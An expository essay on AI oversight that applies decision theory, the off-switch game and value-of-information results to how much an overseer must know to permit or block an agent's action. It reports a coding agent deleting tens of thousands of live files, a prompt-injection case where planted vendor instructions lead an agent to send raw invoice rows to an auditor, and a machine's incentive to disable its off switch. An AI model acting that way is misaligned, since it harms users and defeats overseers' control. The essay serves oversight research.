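# How much an overseer needs to know to permit or block an AI's action

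## The permit-or-block decision and the off-switch game

AI agents are programs that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and sending messages on a user's behalf. Before a step that could do damage, many of them stop and ask for permission. The overseer is the person or system that answers with a ruling of either "permit" or "block". A developer who works with a coding agent may face dozens or hundreds of such requests a day. The overseer can also be automated. The AI company Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that its coding agent would by default send each command to an automated check instead of asking the user. For either kind of overseer, the question is how much it needs to know about a proposed action to rule on it well.

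Suppose an agent asks to run a program that deletes files. The overseer could read the whole program and the agent's reasoning trace, which is the text the model wrote while working towards its request. Or she could read a one-line summary, such as "The program will delete 7,300 temporary files from a test folder, and last night's backup has copies of them all."

In practice she often gets neither. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, and an uninformative approval prompt was among the causes in 31 of them. These prompts show the command but not its effects. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits any code the file contains.

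TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a 2026 accident in which a developer told an agent to rebuild a test environment and leave the working files alone. The environment contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like ordinary folders but point to another place on the computer, in this case to the live files. The agent's cleanup followed the junctions and removed about 55,550 files in under two minutes, 48,218 of them live. An overseer who knew only that most of the files due for deletion were live would have had reason enough to block the cleanup. The agent's reasoning trace might have been less useful, since the agent had taken the junctions for ordinary folders and its reasoning presumably contained the same mistake. The agent could not have supplied the missing fact either, so someone or something else would have had to check where the junctions led.

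There are two main answers to what the overseer should get. The first is a full account of everything the AI observed and worked out on the way to its proposal, including the reasoning trace. The argument for it is that nobody can say in advance which detail will matter. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give an example that seems to support it. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is unremarkable. The action is wrong because of what happened earlier, which a prompt showing only the pending step leaves out.

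The second answer is that the overseer needs only a few facts, namely what the action will probably do, how uncertain that is, and whether anyone can undo it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission systems make the consequences and reversibility of actions clearer. Hossain and colleagues also lean this way in the end. They point out that a complete chronological log contains the evidence, but the reviewer still has to work out which earlier steps bear on the present one. They would rather show her one statement of the combined effect, with links to the events behind it. In the invoice case, the overseer needs only one fact from the agent's history, which is that the attachment consists of raw rows.

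So the dispute is largely about which facts to report. A short report serves the overseer well if its writer can tell which facts would change her ruling. That depends on things she may know and the writer may not, such as what she values or how her computer is set up. Analyzing this precisely requires a measure of how good a ruling is, which decision theory supplies.

### Expected payoff, prior belief and updating

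A payoff is a number that measures how good a result is by the overseer's own values. Let U be her payoff if the action goes ahead minus her payoff if she blocks it. She should permit the action if U is positive and block it if U is negative. Usually she doesn't know U, only that several results are possible and some are likelier than others. The standard advice is then to choose the option with the higher expected payoff, which is the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities.

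Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, works through a warehouse case in which a robot proposes to pull an item off a top shelf at high speed. If the shelf bracket is sound, the likely result is a quick, clean pick, and the expected payoff is +430. If the bracket is about to give way, there is a 70 percent chance that the stack topples (a payoff of −1000), a 20 percent chance that the robot drops the item (−700) and a 10 percent chance of a normal pick (0). The expected payoff is then

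0.7 × (−1000) + 0.2 × (−700) + 0.1 × 0 = −840.

The operator on the warehouse floor cannot see the bracket. She has only her prior belief, the probabilities she holds before getting any new information, which puts the chance of a bad bracket at 30 percent. The expected value of U is then 0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = +49, so she permits the pick. In Tong's story, the robot's cameras and force sensors have already found the bracket partly collapsed, so the pick will probably bring down the stack, even though her decision is sensible given what she believes.

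To update a belief on news, one strikes out every possibility the news excludes and scales up the remaining probabilities until they add up to one. In symbols, the probability of A after learning E is p(A | E) = p(A and E) / p(E). If the operator learns that the bracket is failing, the sound-bracket case drops out, her expected payoff from permitting falls from +49 to −840, and she blocks. News can also shift her belief without making her certain. Suppose she hears a creak that a failing bracket is twice as likely to make as a sound one. Her probability that the bracket is failing rises from 30 percent to about 46 percent. With these payoffs, permitting stops being worthwhile once that probability passes about 34 percent, so the creak alone is enough to make her block, although she still thinks the bracket is more likely sound than not.

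### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small model with a permit-or-block decision to study whether a capable machine would let people switch it off. A machine with a fixed objective has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can achieve nothing once it is off. The researchers wanted to know what sort of machine would lack that reason.

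The game has two players, a human and a robot, which correspond to the overseer and the AI above. There is one possible action, and the AI moves first. It can act at once and bypass the overseer, announce the action and wait for her ruling, or shut itself down. The overseer moves only if the AI waits, and she then either lets the action go ahead or switches the AI off. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes her two options as approving and rejecting a proposal, since rejecting the only action on offer has the same result in this game as switching the AI off. The payoffs, with no action set at zero, are as follows.

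| The AI's move | Overseer blocks | Overseer permits |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | U |
| Act | U | U |
| Shut down | 0 | 0 |

In the second and third rows her choice makes no difference, because the AI has not left it to her.

Both players want to maximize the same payoff, shown in the table. The overseer knows U, but the AI has only a prior belief about it. She cannot write her values down in a form that would let the AI calculate U, but she can tell whether a particular action is good for her, and she permits it exactly when U is zero or more.

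Under these assumptions, the AI does best to wait. If the overseer permits the action, the result is the same as if the AI had acted alone. If she blocks it, the action would have harmed her, so an AI that shares her goals loses nothing by being switched off. Waiting is therefore worth U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, while acting is worth U in both cases and shutting down is always worth 0. Waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better on average if the AI is uncertain whether U is positive or negative. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the reasoning is the same as in a known theorem about the value of information. They use the term "deference" for the AI's choice to leave the decision to a human.

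Neth retells a numerical example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, an AI assistant, could book an expensive hotel for Alice. For all Rob knows, U is equally likely to be any value between −40 and 60, so booking at once has an expected payoff of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice approves. Her approval rules out the negative values, leaving a range from 0 to 60 with an average of 30, so asking has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 30 = 18. If Rob is far more confident, with U between −10 and 90, booking at once yields 40 and asking first yields 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. Rob still does better to ask, but booking at once would be better if asking itself reduced the payoff by more than 0.5.

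The result depends on the overseer ruling according to U. If she tossed a coin instead, the expected payoff of waiting would be an average of the payoffs of acting and shutting down, so the AI could do at least as well by choosing the better of the two itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not show an off switch to its only passenger, a toddler. Neth adds that the guarantee can fail when the AI might mishear the answer, or when it does not choose by expected payoff.

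The game has an obvious gap as a model of the file-deleting agent, though, because its overseer already knows U. Her ruling would be the same whether she received the program, the reasoning trace, a one-line forecast or no report at all, so the game cannot show what she needs to be told. "The Off-Switch Game" acknowledges this simplification, listing uncertainty in the human's information about the robot's plans among the complications left for later work.

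### When each side sees only part of the state

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) fills that gap. The game begins with a state, drawn at random with known probabilities, that describes everything affecting the payoff. The overseer and the AI each observe something about the state, and they may observe different things. The AI can then act, wait or shut down, as in the original game, and if it waits, the overseer permits or blocks the action. U now depends on the state, and it is possible that neither player has seen enough to know U.

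The AI and the overseer have a common payoff, meaning that they still want the same result. Asking permission does not reduce that payoff. Both players know the rules and the probabilities, the overseer reasons correctly, and they play only once. The common payoff is the most important assumption because it removes any motive for the AI to mislead the overseer. The assumption about asking is plainly false of most offices. Users of Claude Code approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this high rate as a sign that many of them approve by reflex, as one would expect if paying attention takes effort and the prompts keep coming. In Tong's game, asking and overseeing each reduce the payoff. Still, assuming that the AI has no motive to mislead and that asking has no effect on the payoff lets one study the effect of information by itself.

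Garber and colleagues illustrate the rules with the File Deletion Game. A user wants to delete some files with an AI's help. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI obtains a piece of deletion code from another agent. The code is either legacy, which works only on version 1.0, or modern, which works only on version 2.0, again with equal probability. Only the AI, which has inspected the code, knows its type. Code that fits the system deletes the files, for a payoff of +3 on version 1.0 and +5 on version 2.0, which runs faster. Modern code crashes a version 1.0 machine, for a payoff of −5. Legacy code on version 2.0 fails to delete the files but does no damage, for a payoff of −1. If the code does not run, the payoff is 0, so each number in the table is also the value of U.

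| The overseer's system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The overseer knows her row, the AI knows its column, and each of the four cells has a probability of one quarter.

Suppose the AI always waits for a ruling and tells her nothing about the code. It asks whatever the code type, so she learns nothing from the request and has to rule on her row alone. On version 1.0, payoffs of +3 and −5 are equally likely and average −1, so she blocks and gets 0. On version 2.0, payoffs of −1 and +5 are equally likely and average +2, so she permits. Each version comes up half the time, so her expected payoff is 1.

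This is more than she would get from a fixed policy, so knowing her own system already helps her. Permitting everything yields an average of (3 − 5 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 0.5, and blocking everything yields 0. But she still makes the wrong decision in two of the four cells, both with legacy code. On version 1.0 she blocks code that would have yielded 3, and on version 2.0 she permits code that yields −1. Since the four cells are equally likely, these two mistakes lower her average payoff by 1, and an overseer who knew both the version and the code type would average 2.

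## What a piece of information is worth to the overseer

In the File Deletion Game, an overseer who knows only her own system averages a payoff of 1, and one who also knows the code type averages 2. A report of the code type is therefore worth 1 to her. The value of a report is always the expected payoff of the best ruling she can make with it, minus the expected payoff of the best ruling she can make without it.

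Write x for the content of the report and E[U | x] for her expected value of U after she has updated on x. Without a report she permits if E[U] is positive and blocks otherwise, so she expects the larger of 0 and E[U], written max(0, E[U]). With the report she expects max(0, E[U | x]). Before reading she doesn't know what x will be, so this has to be averaged over everything the report might contain:

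value of x = E[max(0, E[U | x])] − max(0, E[U]).

The warehouse operator gives the shelf bracket a 30 percent chance of failing and expects +49 from permitting the pick. If the robot were to tell her the bracket's true condition, there is a 0.7 probability she would hear that it is sound, permit the pick and expect 430. There is a 0.3 probability she would hear that it is failing, block the pick and get 0. Her average would then be 0.7 × 430 = 301, so the report is worth 301 − 49 = 252. This equals the 30 percent chance that the report reverses her decision multiplied by the loss of 840 she then avoids.

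As the second calculation shows, the main consequence of the formula is that a report is worth something to the overseer only if it could change her ruling, however much it explains. Suppose the operator already knows that the bracket is failing, and the robot offers a simulation that would predict exactly whether the stack topples, the item drops or the pick succeeds. With a failing bracket, none of these results is better than blocking, so she may as well block in every case. The simulation is therefore worth nothing to her, even though it would remove all her remaining uncertainty.

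### Where the measure comes from

Ronald Howard set out this way of valuing information in a 1966 paper, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984). He was arguing against attempts to apply Claude Shannon's theory of communication to decisions. Shannon's measure of information depends only on probabilities. By that measure, if losing all one's money on the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, news of either contains the same amount of information. Howard objected that the importance of an uncertainty also depends on what is at stake.

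Howard's example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. Without further information, its best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. Learning its own costs in advance would add only 1/96, while learning the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid is only twice as uncertain as the costs, but knowing it is much more useful because the company can then bid just below it or stay out. Learning both would add 29/96, slightly more than the two separate values combined.

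The File Deletion Game has a more extreme case of the same effect. An overseer who doesn't know which version her computer runs, and has no other information, permits the action and averages 0.5. If the AI reports only the code type, her expected payoff from permitting is +1 for legacy code and 0 for modern code, so she still averages 0.5 and the report is worth nothing to her. The same report is worth 1 to an overseer who knows her version. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, call this second quantity the marginal value of the AI's information, meaning its value on top of what the human already knows. They prove that it can be any multiple of the value the information has alone, from zero upwards. An AI that picks facts for the overseer without knowing what she knows can therefore badly misjudge their worth.

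To use the formula, the overseer must also estimate what a report is worth before reading it. Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, worked out the general method for experiments and called it "preposterior" analysis. One finds the best act for each possible result of an experiment, then averages the expected payoffs of those acts, weighting each by the current probability of that result. That average is the first term of the formula. They wrote the book for business decisions, such as whether further sampling is worth its price.

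### Perfect information and the off-switch game

The most useful report would tell the overseer U itself. Howard called this clairvoyance, and its value is an upper limit on what any real report about U can be worth. To calculate it, let G be the average of U counting only the cases where U is positive (and zero for the rest), and let L be the average size of the harm counting only the cases where U is negative. Then E[U] = G − L. An overseer who knows U permits exactly the good actions and expects G. The value of perfect information is therefore

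G − max(0, G − L) = min(G, L).

If a piece of information leads the overseer to block an action she would otherwise have permitted, it is worth L, the harm she avoids. If it leads her to permit an action she would otherwise have blocked, it is worth G, the benefit she would have missed.

The off-switch theorem is a special case. In the original game, the AI is the one that doesn't know U, and by waiting it lets someone who does know U decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the AI gains min(G, L) by waiting, compared with the better of acting and shutting down. In the first version of the hotel example, G is 18 and L is 8, so Rob gains 8 by asking before booking.

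A ruling made with knowledge of U therefore has the same effect for the AI as a perfect report would have for the overseer. Real reports are imperfect, and their value can fall much faster than their quality.

### Why a little information can be worth almost nothing

Suppose the overseer's belief about U follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with mean m and standard deviation s. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, gives the value of perfect information in this case, crediting the result to Schlaifer. With c = |m| / s, it is

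s × [φ(c) − c × Φ(−c)],

where φ(c) is the height of the standard bell curve at c and Φ(−c) is the area of the tail beyond it. With mean 1 and standard deviation 1, perfect information is worth about 0.083. With mean 2 it is worth about 0.008, because the action is now so likely to be good that there is little harm left to avoid.

For an imperfect report, the formula stays the same, except that s becomes the standard deviation of E[U | x], which measures how much the report typically moves her estimate of U. Suppose U has mean 1 and standard deviation 1. If a report explains a quarter of the variance in U, then s is 0.5 and the report is worth about 0.004, or about one twentieth of the value of perfect information.

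| Mean of U (standard deviation 1) | Perfect information | Report explaining a quarter of the variance | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.199 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.004 | about 1/20 |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.000004 | about 1/2,400 |

This is again because information has value only when it changes the overseer's ruling. When the mean is 1, she would permit the action without further information. Perfect information would make her block it about 16 percent of the time, saving an average of 0.53 each time. The partial report makes her block only if it lowers her estimate by more than two of the estimate's standard deviations, which happens about 2 percent of the time. The average saving is then only 0.19, because her new estimate is usually just below zero. When the mean is 0, she starts out undecided, so even a weak report is enough to make her permit or block.

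Bickel's example is an oil company considering a well with an expected value of $10 million and a standard deviation of $20 million. Perfect information is worth $3.96 million if the company maximizes expected value. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the well's true value, so it would explain a quarter of the variance. Bickel reports that practitioners and students find it compelling to value such a survey at half the value of perfect information. The survey is worth about $0.83 million by the formula, well below its cost. Raising the correlation by a quarter, to 0.625, would raise the survey's value by about 80 percent, to $1.5 million.

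The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved a general result of this kind in 1984. Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, restate it and examine its conditions. In the original version there are finitely many states of the world and finitely many things a report can say. A number θ measures how informative the report is, with θ = 0 for a report that contains no information. The theorem needs two further conditions:

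- The probability of each possible report, in each state, changes smoothly as θ rises from zero.
- The decision-maker's best choice also changes without a jump as θ rises from zero, and at θ = 0 it is the same whatever the report says.

The marginal value of information is then zero at θ = 0. If information is worth anything at higher θ, its value must start flat and then steepen, so returns increase over some range.

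An overseer who clearly leans towards one ruling meets the second condition, because a slight shift in her beliefs doesn't change the ruling. The warehouse operator blocks only if her probability of a failing bracket passes about 34 percent. If she starts at 30 percent, a failing bracket must be at least 1.2 times as likely as a sound one to make a noise before hearing it could lead her to block, so listening for a weaker clue has a value of exactly zero.

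Chade and Schlee also give examples where the result fails, two of which matter for oversight. In one, going ahead yields +1 or −1 with equal probability, so the decision-maker is initially indifferent, and the value of information rises in proportion to θ from the start. In the other, the report is usually empty but settles the matter when it isn't. Suppose an inspection catches only one failing bracket in a hundred and never raises a false alarm. It is worth 0.3 × 0.01 × 840 = 2.52 to the operator, one hundredth of the value of knowing the bracket's condition. So a long account that only slightly changes how likely harm seems may be worth nothing to her, while one with a small chance of containing a decisive fact has value in proportion to that chance.

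Researchers disagree about how general these increasing returns to information are. In *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, De Lara and Gilotte identify a condition on the information alone that guarantees them, whatever the decision-maker's preferences. In *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, Whitmeyer (2024) finds that one natural way of measuring the amount of information removes them entirely, while another almost never does. Chade and Schlee think they are hard to rule out in any fairly general model. The practical point for the overseer holds either way, because reports differ in whether they can change her ruling.

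### Free information and the cost of reading

None of the values so far has been negative. In a 1967 paper, "On the Principle of Total Evidence", the statistician I. J. Good gave the classic proof that they cannot be. His argument applies to a ruling as follows.

1. The overseer chooses whichever ruling has the higher expected payoff by her own probabilities.
2. She updates correctly on whatever the report says, and expects to do so. Her present estimate of U is then the average of the estimates she might hold after reading.
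3. Reading costs nothing.
4. Her having the report doesn't change her options, their payoffs or anyone else's behaviour.

After reading the report, she could still give the ruling she would have given anyway. By the second premise, planning to do so has the same expected payoff as not reading. But she can also switch whenever the report makes the other ruling look better, which can only raise that payoff. So free information never lowers her expected payoff, and raises it if there is any chance that she will have good reason to switch.

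This guarantee holds only on average, so a true report can still lead her to a worse result. Suppose a failing bracket creaks 40 percent of the time and a sound one 20 percent. The operator hears a creak with probability 0.26, and when she does, she blocks. In more than half of those cases the bracket is sound and she gives up a good pick. Listening is still worth about 41 to her because a collapse is so much worse than a missed pick.

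The second premise is hard for a human reader to satisfy. Amin and colleagues study people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information when both rest partly on the same evidence. For example, a doctor might count a test result again when the recommendation already reflects it. In their model, this error can leave the human worse off with a weak but informative AI than with no AI.

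This can happen in the warehouse. A noise that is 1.1 times as likely from a failing bracket as from a sound one should raise the operator's probability of failure to 32 percent, and she should still permit. If the robot's warning is based on the same noise but she counts the warning as a second noise, her probability rises above 34 percent and she blocks, giving up an expected payoff of about 23. The error is in how she combines the evidence, and telling her what the warning is based on may prevent it.

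The fourth premise can fail when another player reacts to what the overseer knows. If that player wants a different result, its reaction can leave her worse off. In the partially observable off-switch game, the AI may wait more or less often when she is better informed. But she and the AI share a payoff and could always act as if she had learned nothing new, so extra information never lowers their expected payoff if they play the best pair of strategies.

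The third premise fails in nearly every real case. A developer who spent two minutes on each of 100 requests a day would lose more than three hours. Economists use the term rational inattention for the choice to decide on incomplete information because getting or absorbing the rest would take too much time or effort. For the overseer, this means reading a report only if it is worth more than the time and effort it takes to read. That effort may also grow over the day as she tires.

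In the earlier normal example with mean 1, suppose that reading a full account, which reveals U, takes effort equivalent to 0.05. The account is worth 0.083, so the overseer gains 0.033 by reading it. A partial report that explains a quarter of the variance might take effort equivalent to only 0.01, but it is worth 0.004, so she would do better to permit the action without reading it. Skimming can be worse than both reading everything and reading nothing. Radner and Stiglitz's theorem implies the same for anyone who pays for information by the unit, since the first small amount costs something and adds next to nothing.

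The best result would come from a short report that led her to the same rulings as the full account. With 0.01 deducted for the effort of reading, it would gain her 0.073, more than twice what she gets from the full account. This is the reason to look for the minimum she needs to know. Good's theorem shows that a full account can't hurt an ideal reader if reading it takes no effort. When reading does take effort, the theorem is no reason to give her the full account if a decision-sufficient summary, one that allows equally good rulings, is available.

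### Ruling out observations with a diagram

To calculate the value of each possible report, the overseer needs probabilities and payoffs that she may not have, but she can dismiss some observations without them. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, calls an observation material if the decision-maker's highest attainable expected payoff would fall without it. An immaterial observation is worth nothing to an overseer who has all her other observations.

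The test for materiality uses an influence diagram, which has a node for each uncertain quantity, each decision and each payoff. Arrows show what affects what, and an arrow into a decision shows what the decision-maker sees when she makes it. To test an observation, one looks for a path from it to a payoff that the decision can affect, treating the decision and all her other observations as known. The path can run along arrows in either direction, and two rules determine whether it is blocked:

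- If the path passes through a quantity she knows, that quantity blocks it, unless the path's two arrows both point into it.
- If the two arrows do both point into a quantity, that quantity blocks the path unless she knows it or something it affects.

If every path is blocked, the observation is immaterial.

In the File Deletion Game, suppose the AI can also tell the overseer which agent supplied the code, and that some agents write mostly modern code. The supplier affects the payoff only through the code type. The supplier's name may therefore help her guess the code type if she doesn't know it, but it is worth nothing once she does, whatever the probabilities and payoffs are. If a careless supplier might also have left some other defect in the code, the supplier can affect the payoff through that defect too, and the name may be worth something even when she knows the code type.

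The test can show that an observation is worthless, but not that it has value. It doesn't rule out a faint creak, because the bracket's condition affects both the noise and the payoff, but the creak is too weak to change the operator's ruling. For a single decision, the test is complete, meaning that it rules out every observation that can be ruled out from the diagram's structure alone. For several linked decisions, van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt found a complete test in 2022 for "soluble" diagrams, in which the decisions can be worked out one at a time. Carey's thesis makes progress towards a complete test for the remaining, "insoluble" diagrams by showing that, in many of them, an observation that the strongest existing test fails to rule out can be material.

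### How hard the value is to compute

For one ruling with only a few possible states and reports, the formula takes a few lines of arithmetic. It is harder to calculate when an overseer makes many rulings in sequence, or when her payoffs aren't known in advance. In *What You Earn from What You Learn*, Berker, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) leave the payoffs unspecified, requiring only that none is negative, and ask for the largest factor by which the information could multiply the decision-maker's expected payoff.

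In their example, a used-car buyer is equally likely to face a good car or a lemon. If buying the good car and declining the lemon are equally desirable and nothing else has any value, the buyer succeeds half the time without an inspection and always with one, so the inspection doubles the expected payoff. On this measure, information can at most double the expected payoff of any single choice between two options. A low maximum is useful because it limits the value of the information for every set of payoffs, including those of an overseer who can't write her values down.

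For longer decision problems, Berker and colleagues prove that deciding whether perfect information can reach a given multiple is NP-complete. No known method solves all problems in this class quickly, although software often handles practical cases well. The task becomes manageable when only a few situations look the same to the decision-maker at any one point.

They also ask how much a decision-maker who has forgotten some of what she saw or did earlier would gain from remembering it. An overseer on her eightieth request of the day is in a similar position, and in a case like the invoice example, the forgotten step may be the one that matters. Computing the value of recall is even harder. It belongs to a class of problems believed to lie beyond NP, so the software that handles many NP-complete problems can't be applied to it directly. These results concern the search for the most favourable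 payoffs. Once the payoffs and probabilities are fixed, we can again use the formula to calculate the value of a report for a single ruling.

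## When a summary is enough for the ruling

A summary is decision-sufficient if the overseer can expect the same payoff with it as with the full account. To put this exactly, let x be the full account and T(x) a summary that someone could write from x alone. The condition is

E[max(0, E[U | T(x)])] = E[max(0, E[U | x])],

where every expectation takes into account what the overseer already knows. The left side can never be larger, because a reader of the full account could always work out the summary and rule on that. The two sides are equal exactly when no wording of the summary covers both an account that should make her permit the action and an account that should make her block it. The accounts behind one wording may differ in every other respect.

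Suppose the warehouse robot's full account consists of thousands of camera frames and force readings, which together show whether the shelf bracket is sound. The operator can rule just as well from the summary "bracket failing", because the correct ruling is the same for every set of readings it could describe.

A summary that fails this test may still be good enough. Take all the accounts covered by one possible wording. Let G be the average benefit from those that favour permitting and L the average harm from those that favour blocking, with each average taken over the whole group and counting the other accounts as zero. The overseer has to give one ruling for the whole group, so she loses the smaller of G and L, by the same argument that gave min(G, L) as the value of perfect information. The summary's loss is the average of min(G, L) over all the wordings. A summary is decision-sufficient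 to within ε if its loss is at most ε.

For example, suppose the robot bases its summary on photographs alone, and one failing bracket in twenty looks straight in a photograph. The operator permits the pick when the summary is "bracket looks straight", which is a mistake in 0.3 × 0.05 = 1.5 percent of all picks. These mistakes cause an average harm of 840 each, so they lower her expected value by 12.6. She expects 288.4 with the summary, compared with 301 if she knows the bracket's true condition and 49 if she has no report.

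The shortest decision-sufficient summary is always a single word. If the robot chooses correctly between "permit" and "block", its recommendation separates the accounts as the definition requires. But to choose correctly, it has to know how bad a toppled stack would be for this operator, and it needs any relevant information that only she has. The writer of a longer summary doesn't need to know as much about the reader. The older theories of information start from the extreme case, in which the writer knows nothing about the decision.

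### Summaries that serve every decision

The statistician Ronald Fisher introduced the idea of a sufficient statistic in 1920. It is a summary of data that leaves the reader with the same belief about an unknown quantity as the full data would, whatever she believed beforehand. Suppose an agent tests its cleanup program on 20 similar folders and records which tests destroyed a live file. The number of failures is a sufficient statistic for the program's failure rate, since it doesn't matter which folders they were in.

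An overseer who would block the program after a single failure only needs to know whether there were any failures, not how many. One who would accept up to three needs to know whether there were more than three. The number of failures is enough for both of them, and for a manager deciding how much time to spend on fixing the program. Fisher's condition is stricter than decision sufficiency because it requires a summary to be enough for every use of the data, not just one ruling.

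David Blackwell reached a similar standard in the early 1950s by comparing sources of information. As *Two Remarks on Blackwell's Theorem* (Lehrer and Shmaya, 2008) restates his result, one source is better than another if it yields at least as high an expected payoff in every decision problem, whatever the options, payoffs and prior beliefs. Blackwell proved that this happens exactly when someone with the better source could imitate the other by adding noise, without learning anything more about the state. Someone with a full account can imitate its summary by leaving things out, so the full account is always at least as good. The summary is equally good for every decision about the state only if it meets Fisher's condition.

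Lehrer and Shmaya call Blackwell's ordering too restrictive because it often ranks neither of two sources above the other. They propose a weaker test for a decision-maker who can hear a source's report and then withdraw for a payoff of zero, much as an overseer can block an action. One source passes the test against another if she can get a positive payoff with it whenever she can with the other.

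Lehrer and Shmaya give an example with four states, which could stand for code that is either legacy or modern and either signed or unsigned. One source always reveals the code type. The other reveals either the code type or the signature, each half of the time. Blackwell's ordering doesn't rank these two, but the second source passes the weaker test against the first, because whenever knowing the code type would be profitable, the overseer can act on it in the half of cases where she hears it and block in the rest. Her payoff may be only half as large, though, so passing the test doesn't show that a summary loses nothing. They also find that requiring at least as large a payoff in every problem with a withdrawal option gives Blackwell's ordering again.

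When two separate reports are compared, a ruling can need less information than other decisions because it is a choice between only two options. Bertschinger and Rauh (2014), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, give a test for when one report is at least as good as another in every two-option decision. Each rule the overseer could follow in response to a report gives a list of how often she would permit the action in each state. The better report must make available every such list that the other does. This ordering is the same as Blackwell's when there are two states, and weaker when there are more (*Comparisons of Experiments in Moral Hazard Problems*, 2025).

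A similar relaxation applies to decisions in which the states have a natural order and higher actions are more valuable in higher states. For instance, an overseer might rank states higher when fewer live files are at risk, and be more willing to permit the action in higher states. *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures* (2024) explains that Blackwell's ordering allows only noise that is the same in every state, while the ordering Lehmann introduced for these decisions in 1988 also allows noise that depends on the state. Lehmann's ordering can therefore rank more pairs of sources.

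But neither relaxation makes a lossless summary shorter. Suppose the chance that a bracket is sound is 90 percent under one account and 80 percent under another, and both are summarized as "probably sound." An overseer who gains 15 if the bracket is sound and loses 85 if it isn't should permit the pick in the first case, where her expected payoff is +5, and block it in the second, where it is −5. The summary doesn't let her tell the two cases apart. A similar example can be built for any two different beliefs, using only two options and a payoff that rises as the state improves. A summary that has to work for every ruling about the state must therefore preserve the exact belief. It can be shortened further only if there is some limit on what the overseer cares about.

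### Marschak's payoff-relevant description

*The Payoff-Relevant Description of States and Acts* (1963), by the economist Jacob Marschak, starts from the decision-maker's payoffs and is the direct precursor of the idea of decision sufficiency. His later paper, *Economics of Information Systems* (1969), gives the rule: two states of the world count as one unless some option has a different payoff in each, and two options count as one unless their payoffs differ in some state.

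Whether two things count as the same depends on the purpose. Marschak observes that a gallon of whiskey and a gallon of gasoline cost the same to transport over 100 miles, so a haulier who considers only cost can treat them alike, though the customer can't. An overseer whose payoff from blocking is always zero can treat two states as the same if U is the same in both. For example, she can treat two deletion programs as the same if they differ only in the order in which they remove the same files and that order doesn't matter to her.

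Linglib's *Partition-Decision Adjunction* applies the same grouping to questions. It groups possible worlds by the payoffs of all the options, so an option that is best in one world is best in every world in the same group. Any question whose answer identifies the group therefore settles the decision.

When the reporter is certain of the state, this description still gives more detail than a ruling needs, because the overseer should permit an action whether it is worth +3 or +5. When the reporter is uncertain, the sizes of the possible gain and loss matter. In the File Deletion Game, "an even chance of success" fits both versions if the overseer doesn't know the code type. But she should block on version 1.0, where the possible loss is larger than the gain, and permit on version 2.0, where it is smaller.

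Marschak also divides the calculation between a statistician and the employer who hires them. The statistician uses the data to work out the probabilities of only those events that affect the employer's payoff. The employer, or an adviser, then combines these probabilities with the payoff of each action in each event. Marschak is sceptical of statisticians who judge a forecast by their own standards, such as the length of a confidence interval, because it is hard to see how that length affects a seller's profit.

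When reporting all the probabilities is too expensive or impossible, Marschak allows a condensed message, such as the probability that a quantity falls within a certain range. The choice of range should depend on what the message adds to the employer's payoff and what it costs, not on the statistician's tastes. Similarly, a coding agent might report only the chance that its program deletes more than ten live files, if the overseer's answer would change at about ten.

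### Outcome probabilities and outcome values

Marschak's division of labour between statistician and employer reappears in Tong's game, this time between an AI and its overseer. The AI knows how likely each outcome of its proposal is, and the human knows how much she values each outcome. The expected payoff combines the two:

E[U] = sum over outcomes o of p(o) × v(o),

where p(o) is the probability of an outcome and v(o) is its value to her, with the payoff from blocking set at zero. In the warehouse, Tong fills in the numbers as follows.

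| Outcome of the pick | Probability if the bracket is sound | Probability if it is failing | Value to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent faster, no incident | 0.80 | 0 | +500 |
| Faster, minor misalignment | 0.15 | 0 | +200 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Item dropped | 0 | 0.20 | −700 |
| Stack topples | 0 | 0.70 | −1000 |

The robot knows which column of probabilities applies, and only the operator knows the value of each outcome. With a sound bracket, the expected payoff is 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 + 0.05 × 0 = +430. With a failing one it is −840, as before. If the robot reports the probabilities that apply, she can therefore rule as well as if she knew the bracket's condition.

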